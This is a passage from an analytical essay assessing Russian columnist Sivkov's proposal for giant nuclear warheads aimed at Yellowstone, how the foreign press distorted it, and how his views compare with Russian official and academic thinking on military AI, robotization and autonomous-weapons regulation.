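The claim about numbers is true of money and conventional forces but much less true of nuclear weapons, where Sivkov's own 2015 column refers to treaties that keep the two arsenals at parity. If Sivkov's 2016 estimate was right, Russia could answer even a massive missile strike with most of its nuclear forces intact, so it already had the deterrent he had asked for in 2015. It is also not obvious that deterrence needs giant warheads to get past missile defences. *One Hundred Nuclear Wars* (Blair, Esin and colleagues, 2011), a joint American and Russian study, simulated nuclear exchanges and described deterrence as stable with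 smaller forces, off alert, against limited defences.

To deter the United States, the threat would also have to convince American leaders that nuclear strikes could trigger a catastrophic eruption or earthquake, and the U.S. Geological Survey has told the public that they could not. A 100-megaton warhead would still be terrible if it hit a city, but Russia can destroy American cities with the warheads it has. Charges hidden on the seabed would deter the Americans only if they knew about them, and they would then have strong reason to search for the charges and perhaps to strike first. Sivkov's claim that the chance of a large nuclear war would fall to zero ignores this danger, as well as accidents and false alarms.

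The basalt under Siberia would not protect Russia from ash and sulphur in the stratosphere. Pavel Konstantinov, a climatologist at Moscow State University, said in RT's *Климатолог Константинов* (2026) that ash from Yellowstone would spread evenly around the earth within one or two weeks and bring something like a nuclear winter. The American climatologist Kristina Dahl, whom Vesti quoted the same day, expected temporary cooling and harm to agriculture, but thought civilization would survive. They disagree about how bad the effects would be, but neither suggests that Russia would escape them. The geologist Philipp Ruprecht also expected food shortages that everyone would feel, according to *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*'s *Ученый Рупрехт назвал вулкан, извержение которого затронет всю планету* (2026), although he told readers not to worry about it. Russia seems badly placed to cope because it is cold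 and has a short growing season.

Sivkov saw part of the problem. He called the ocean explosions "clean" because they would raise no large dust clouds, but he also wrote that they might well set off Yellowstone, which would raise such clouds anyway. The waves would also hit people in Canada, in Mexico and along the whole Atlantic coast of Europe, regardless of their views on NATO.

All nuclear deterrence involves some threat of self-harm, so this objection does not defeat the proposal if the danger is an invasion that would destroy the Russian state. The objection is much stronger against the aims of 2018, which included getting sanctions lifted. Deterring an attack requires only that the other side do nothing, whereas Washington would have to act to lift sanctions. Moscow would have to convince it that Russia would wreck the world's harvests, including its own, over a trade restriction,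 and that threat would be hard to believe.

The talks he wanted have gone badly. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, leaving no binding cap for the first time since 1972, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains. The expiry also weakens one of his practical arguments for the giant warheads he recommended in 2015, which was that the treaties limited how many weapons Russia could have but not how powerful each one was.

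When Russian state television listed American targets early in 2019, it chose military sites, some of them long closed, including an air base that had become a business park, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019). Nikolai Patrushev, then head of Russia's Security Council, did bring up Yellowstone, claiming that Americans would need to resettle in Ukraine and Russia after an eruption. Introvigne reports that Russians online responded by joking that the volcano was their country's third ally, after the army and the navy.

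### How the press retold it

Most of the English coverage goes back to one article, The Sydney Morning Herald's *Russian analyst urges nuclear attack on Yellowstone National Park*. The headline is wrong, because Sivkov was urging Russia to build a weapon capable of such an attack, not to carry one out. In the translated column, he wrote that the mere possibility of using the weapon should end any thought of aggression against Russia, and that its appearance would remove the threat of a large war.

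The error grew as other outlets copied it. Business Insider's *A Russian 'Doctor of Military Sciences' says Moscow should just nuke Yellowstone* at least added a condition, "if tensions boil over". DeMaria's article for The Week, *Russian geologist thinks Vladimir Putin can trigger a super volcano in America*, wrongly called him a geologist and stated that he "wants Russia to attack the U.S." A blog post, *The consequences will be catastrophic for the United States* (2015), claimed that he had called on Moscow to launch the strike. The Ukrainian site Censor.NET took its version, *Russian analyst urges nuclear attack on the United States*, from the American conspiracy site Infowars, but included the remark that nobody in the Kremlin could take him seriously.

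The Herald also seems to have exaggerated one of his claims. It quoted him as saying that a tsunami from the San Andreas Fault could destroy the infrastructure of the United States. The machine translation is garbled at that point but mentions the Pacific coast, so he probably meant only the infrastructure there.

The newspapers had reason to find the column alarming. Sivkov described in some detail how Russia could deliver the weapons, and a deterrent works only if its owner seems ready to use it. The American blogger who quoted the column on 31 March called him a loon, but described the weapons' purpose more accurately than the newspapers did, as a way to bully the United States into staying out of Russia's quarrels with its neighbours. Sivkov would have called that defence, but "bully" was a fairly accurate word by October 2018, when he added sanctions to the list of US actions the weapons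 were meant to deter.

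## How far Sivkov's views match Russian military thinking on AI

Like the people who shape Russian military AI, Sivkov thinks forces must react faster and fight more cheaply. His views can't be compared with theirs on whether a person must approve each attack or whether autonomous weapons need international limits, because neither his VPK columns on missile strikes and giant warheads nor the reports of his 2026 comments include his view on either question.

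The most recent official source is Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defence minister in charge of digital technology, who gave an interview to the newspaper Kommersant on 24 November 2026. The most recent source from military science is Vasily Burenok, a retired major general who has written on AI for years. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) identified Burenok as the president of RARAN, the academy where Sivkov is a deputy president. Burenok had also headed the defence ministry's 46th research institute, which studies what weapons Russia should develop and buy, and remained close to it.

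### Burenok's case for robots

Burenok (2025), in *Роботизация поля боя* ("Battlefield Robotization"), begins with the failure of crewed weapons in the current war. Tanks can't storm defended positions because missiles and drones destroy them, so crews use them as armoured artillery, firing from cover. Infantry carriers deliver soldiers but can't support their attack. The improvised cages that protect vehicles from drones also obstruct their guns. Crewed aircraft have almost vanished from above the front, and ordinary trucks can't get closer to it than 20 to 40 kilometres. Many wounded soldiers die because drones make it slow and dangerous to carry them out.

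His remedy is to robotize every type of ground weapon, take people off the battlefield as far as possible, and have AI do most of the work of analysing the situation and preparing decisions. He expects assault units of remotely controlled robots in the near future, perhaps including armed robot dogs. He also wants uncrewed armour, uncrewed supply transport and cheap weapons against drones, such as lasers.

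Burenok gives researchers five priorities:

- Decide which combat and support tasks robots should do.
- Make robots more autonomous, so that operators have less to do.
- Move from single robots to groups.
- Make robots work together with conventional weapons.
- Make robots safer, more reliable, and easier to check and manufacture.

Burenok gives most attention to groups of robots. Specialists would write a library of combat scenarios, test them in simulation and then try them on real robots in exercises. Given a mission, the control software would pick the closest scenario, simulate the fight repeatedly with the actual data and choose the best plan. If the enemy destroyed some robots, others could take over their tasks. He concedes that nobody has yet used such groups in real combat, where the surroundings are unpredictable.

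According to Fink, Burenok argued in 2021 that similar situations do not recur in combat, which makes it practically impossible to write algorithms for every case of command. That seems to conflict with the scenario library, which is useful only if new missions resemble old ones. The objection may be weaker for a few robots with a narrow task than for an army, and the repeated simulation is presumably meant to address it, but Burenok doesn't explain how far a mission can depart from the scenario before the plan fails.

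The six-page article relies largely on news sites and Telegram channels for current weapons, and it has no loss figures or test results. Burenok mentions an American plan to replace over 30 percent of the combat vehicles in army brigades with robots by 2030, but not the Russian defence ministry's own goal, set in 2014, of robotizing 30 percent of combat power by 2025, the year he was writing. His diagnosis is still credible because he spent his career on weapons planning and has little to gain from admitting that the planners were wrong about tanks.

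### Who decides to fire

*Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023) reports that the ministry's stated policy is to leave the final decision to a human commander. A ministry document of March 2023 requires human control over many aspects of military AI, though not necessarily all. Bendett adds that some Russian experts expect the military to eventually let machines make decisions.

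Shcherbinin said that the Defence Ministry was introducing AI systems for analysing the battlefield and that some were already on trial in combat. The software can recommend what to strike and with which weapon, according to Kommersant's summary, *В Минобороны рассказали о боевой апробации ИИ-систем* (2026). *Щербинин: ИИ для принятия решений в бою проходит боевую апробацию* (2026), from the state news agency RIA Novosti, refers more dramatically to AI for making decisions in battle, but the words it quotes from Shcherbinin don't go that far. Neither report says whether a person has to approve each recommended strike.

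Earlier official statements contradicted one another. Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, surveyed Russian discussion of "killer robots" in official statements, press reports, think-tank studies and military journals. She found that officials gave foreigners one message and the home audience another. At the UN, Russian diplomats described autonomous weapons as a technology of the future and accepted the need for human control. In 2021 Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, announced that Russia had begun producing robots that could fight on their own. Nadibaidze interprets the contradiction as a sign that the debate was still open. The minister and the diplomats could equally have been serving the same policy while addressing different audiences, and public statements alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

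In some of her examples, "human control" does not require a person to approve each attack. Sergei Abramov of the state arms group Rostec said in 2019 that many of its new weapons could select a target, and that the operator must be completely certain of the target before switching a machine to full autonomy. In a later experiment, a drone found a target and sent the coordinates to a ground vehicle, which would then decide whether to attack while an operator watched through the cameras.

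Burenok now favours autonomy more than he did, or at least says less about its dangers. In the 2021 article that Fink reviewed, he warned that designers who let a system plan its own behaviour and rewrite its own algorithms were taking "a very risky path". In 2025 he called for fewer people in the control loop and did not repeat the warning. The two positions are compatible if a person still gives the order to fire. Many of the machines he describes are remotely controlled, but he doesn't say that a person must give that order.

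In *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Marcinek and Han (2023) examined how much autonomy the Russian military would give machines and compared its ambitions with what it had delivered. They concluded that Russian leaders might accept fully autonomous systems once these became technically feasible. The V2U drone makes this forecast look reasonable, since by Beskrestnov's account it can pick out a train on its own.

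### What AI should do in command

Shcherbinin described AI in command as a kind of analyst. The software collects information from sensors, satellites and open sources, updates a model of the situation, and identifies the objects in it and how they are connected. It then suggests targets and compares the available weapons by speed, range, accuracy and cost.

He distinguished this from automated command. In the full interview, *«ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства»* (2026), he described "Svod", a set of linked digital services that lets units share target data and follow the situation in the air, on the ground and in the radio spectrum. Both commanders and ordinary soldiers can use it. In December 2025 Belousov had ordered the military to introduce Svod in all its groupings by September 2026, and Shcherbinin said that all six were using it by then "to one extent or another". By that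 standard, even a grouping with a few dozen users would meet the deadline.

Much of the AI now in use is more routine. The Defence Ministry's television channel Zvezda reported in *Щербинин: ИИ стал ключевым фактором достижения военного преимущества* (2026) that a system for searching and summarizing restricted documents had more than 1,400 users in one day.

Burenok argues more strongly for speed. He writes that the cycle of finding a target, deciding, assigning a weapon and checking the result has shrunk to minutes or even seconds, and that people now slow it down. Sivkov shares this concern, as his 2018 missile timings and his hopes for the Rassvet satellites show, but the remedies he has recommended on record do not include AI.

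The theory Sivkov took from Eduard Shevelev brings him closer to the academic debate. In *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, Puranen and Kukkola (2025) compared Russian and Chinese writing on AI in war. For Russia, they collected articles from military and foreign-policy journals published between January 2014 and October 2024, sorted the references to AI by theme, and condensed the themes into seven "core assumptions". They used official documents and news reports for context. The seven assumptions make comparison with China possible, but they don't show how many Russian writers hold each one.

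One text they quote is a 2020 article by Riabchuk, who expects AI to turn battle into a contest between combat systems that behave as "complex intellectual-informational" organisms. This is close to Shevelev's idea of a combat system with an intellect of its own. But both could have drawn on Soviet military science, which had long treated command as a problem in cybernetics, so the similarity isn't evidence that Riabchuk had read Sivkov.

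Puranen and Kukkola also found that some Russians treat AI as a multiplier, with estimates that it could make weapons five to fifteen times as effective, while others think it changes the nature of military power. Sivkov's 2018 criticism of the old Soviet coefficients would place him nearer the second group, although he was not writing about AI. The multipliers deserve scepticism. Making drones five times as likely to hit a tank doesn't make an army five times as strong if it has too few drones, or no infantry to hold the ground.

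Puranen and Kukkola conclude that Russian writers generally give AI a supporting role in command, whereas Chinese writers expect human and machine intelligence to merge. Bendett reports that some Russian military researchers are cautious partly because they think a neural network learns only from the examples and manuals its trainers give it. They argue that it would therefore miss the risky or inventive solution that a good commander might find. This argument is weaker against software that trains by playing simulated battles against itself, since it can discover moves that no manual contains. How well those moves would work in a real war depends on how closely the simulation matches it.

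### Matching the West or finding something cheaper

Sivkov clearly prefers asymmetric responses. Over the years he has favoured giant warheads, jamming and cheap interceptor drones, which otherwise have little in common.

Marcinek and Han saw a growing consensus in Russia that AI and robots might be an asymmetric response, because a cheap robotic force would make the adversary's expensive weapons a poor investment and reduce Russia's need for soldiers. Puranen and Kukkola also list asymmetry among their seven assumptions, but they admit that Russian authors do not often connect it with AI explicitly. They infer the link from descriptions of AI as both a decisive opportunity and a serious threat. Their admission is more credible because it weakens their own finding, and it suggests that Marcinek and Han's word "consensus" is probably too strong, at least for the journals.

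Nadibaidze cites a clearer Russian statement from Sivkov's own weekly, VPK. In a 2019 article, Aleksey Bytyev and Lyudmila Smirnova argued that Russia spends far less than its rivals and should concentrate on a few key trends instead of trying to catch up everywhere.

Official practice looks more like imitation. As examples of the technology Russia needs, Shcherbinin cited products of two American companies, Palantir and Anduril, and he said his ministry was working in the same direction. Russia set up the Advanced Research Foundation in 2012 as its counterpart to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Bendett compares the ministry's AI department, opened in 2022, with an American one. Burenok also follows American projects closely. He describes a planned American network that would identify targets and assign weapons automatically, and says other countries are taking a similar path to the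 one he recommends.

Burenok combines the two approaches, which are compatible because Russia can copy American software and use it to direct cheap drones. He complains that shooting down drones often costs more than it is worth, and Sivkov praises the Yolka interceptor for the same reason. Burenok prefers lasers and similar weapons, and notes that the US Army ordered 17 prototypes in five years. The advantage of interceptor drones is that Russia already uses them.

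AI itself is probably not cheap enough to be an asymmetric weapon. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but StateWatch found that AI makes a ground robot considerably more expensive. Nadibaidze also points out that Russia relied heavily on foreign semiconductors. A response to the West that needs imported chips leaves Russia exposed to export controls.

Burenok and Sivkov disagree on nuclear weapons. Burenok writes that the war has not changed the tasks, structure or composition of Russia's strategic forces, and he wants new thinking only about conventional forces. Sivkov's giant warheads, whether a dozen or fifty, have no obvious place in that view.

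### Rules for autonomous weapons

Russia has opposed binding limits on autonomous weapons for years. Nadibaidze found that its diplomats rejected any new regulation, including a ban, in the UN expert group on these weapons. They argued that autonomous systems could avoid some human errors and spare soldiers' lives, and that hasty rules might hold back technical progress.

They also wanted a favourable definition. The Russian ministry's working definition of an autonomous weapons system covers uncrewed equipment "that is not a munition". It is broader than the usual definition because it includes equipment under remote control, such as a robot that an operator steers by radio. It is also narrower, because it could leave out a drone that finds its own target and destroys itself on impact, if Russia classed the drone as a munition. Such drones are among the weapons that a treaty would most need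 to cover.

A review conference for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons opened in Geneva in November 2026. That day, Reuters expected both Washington and Moscow to resist negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons, in a report carried as The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026). A dispute over observers' rights then disrupted the start, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Four days later, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) still described Russia as the obstacle.

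The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, though some talks will continue. More than 100 states had wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so one government can block a proposal. An all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections, and the delegates agreed only to work out "by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) takes this account from The Guardian.

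Russia's position makes sense if, as a Ukrainian official has said, the country is ahead of Ukraine in putting neural networks on drones. It fits less well with statements by some senior Russians. Nikolai Patrushev called for regulation of military AI in 2019, and Dmitry Medvedev suggested in 2021 that some forms of AI might need a ban. The journal of RARAN, Sivkov's academy, published an article in 2023 on the need to assess the risks of AI, so the subject was familiar there.

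His view of arms control in general is only weak evidence of how he would see a new treaty. His 2015 plan took advantage of a gap in the nuclear treaties. He might well dislike a new one, but he might also welcome one that restricted the United States.

### How much a columnist can show about state thinking

There are good reasons to take Sivkov seriously as a source on Russian military thinking. He spent twelve years in a General Staff research centre and holds a post in an academy that Burenok was leading in 2021. VPK was not a fringe outlet, since Burenok published an article on drones there in 2016. Puranen and Kukkola argue that a country's ideas about war come from academics and think-tank analysts as well as ministers and generals. By that standard, a columnist with Sivkov's background is part of Russia's debate about war.

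Sivkov's agreement with officials is weaker evidence of a link between them than it looks. Almost everyone who writes about modern war wants a faster link between sensor and weapon. Puranen and Kukkola found that Chinese authors want it too, and that both Russia and China measure themselves against American systems. Sivkov could have reached the same view from press coverage. Unusual proposals that he made first and the state later adopted would be stronger evidence.

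No Russian official is known to have adopted Sivkov's plan to use giant warheads on Yellowstone or the San Andreas Fault. The closest Russian weapon is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Vladimir Putin announced in March 2018, but Putin listed its targets as carrier groups, coastal fortifications and infrastructure. By contrast, Fink credits Burenok with leading the research behind a concept of deterrence by precision strikes that later entered Russian doctrine.

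The scholars reviewed here also make little use of Sivkov's work. Shamanov, Kulakov and colleagues used a Sivkov column in RARAN's journal, but only for figures on NATO air power, not for a theory of war or for Russian policy. Puranen and Kukkola discuss dozens of Russian writers, Burenok prominently among them, without mentioning Sivkov. Nadibaidze draws on several VPK articles, none of them by Sivkov. He may simply have written little about AI, so these omissions are not evidence about his standing on missiles or air defence.

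The press also distorts the picture, because editors have reason to choose an expert's most striking remark. Both Vesti and Life.ru put Sivkov's figure of 99.9 percent in their headlines. His 2015 column became famous abroad for the same reason, while his much more careful estimate of American cruise missiles attracted less notice. Officials have incentives too, and Shcherbinin was unlikely to tell Kommersant that his ministry had missed its deadline. But Shcherbinin, unlike Sivkov, is responsible for what he describes when he says that the military is testing a system in combat.

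Puranen and Kukkola warn that Russian military science does not fully match what the armed forces prepare for. They write that while theorists discussed information superiority and wars without contact, the military kept planning for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence. Even professional journals, including the General Staff's own, are therefore an imperfect guide to Russian policy, and a newspaper column needs still more support from official documents, budgets or weapons in service before anyone treats it as evidence.
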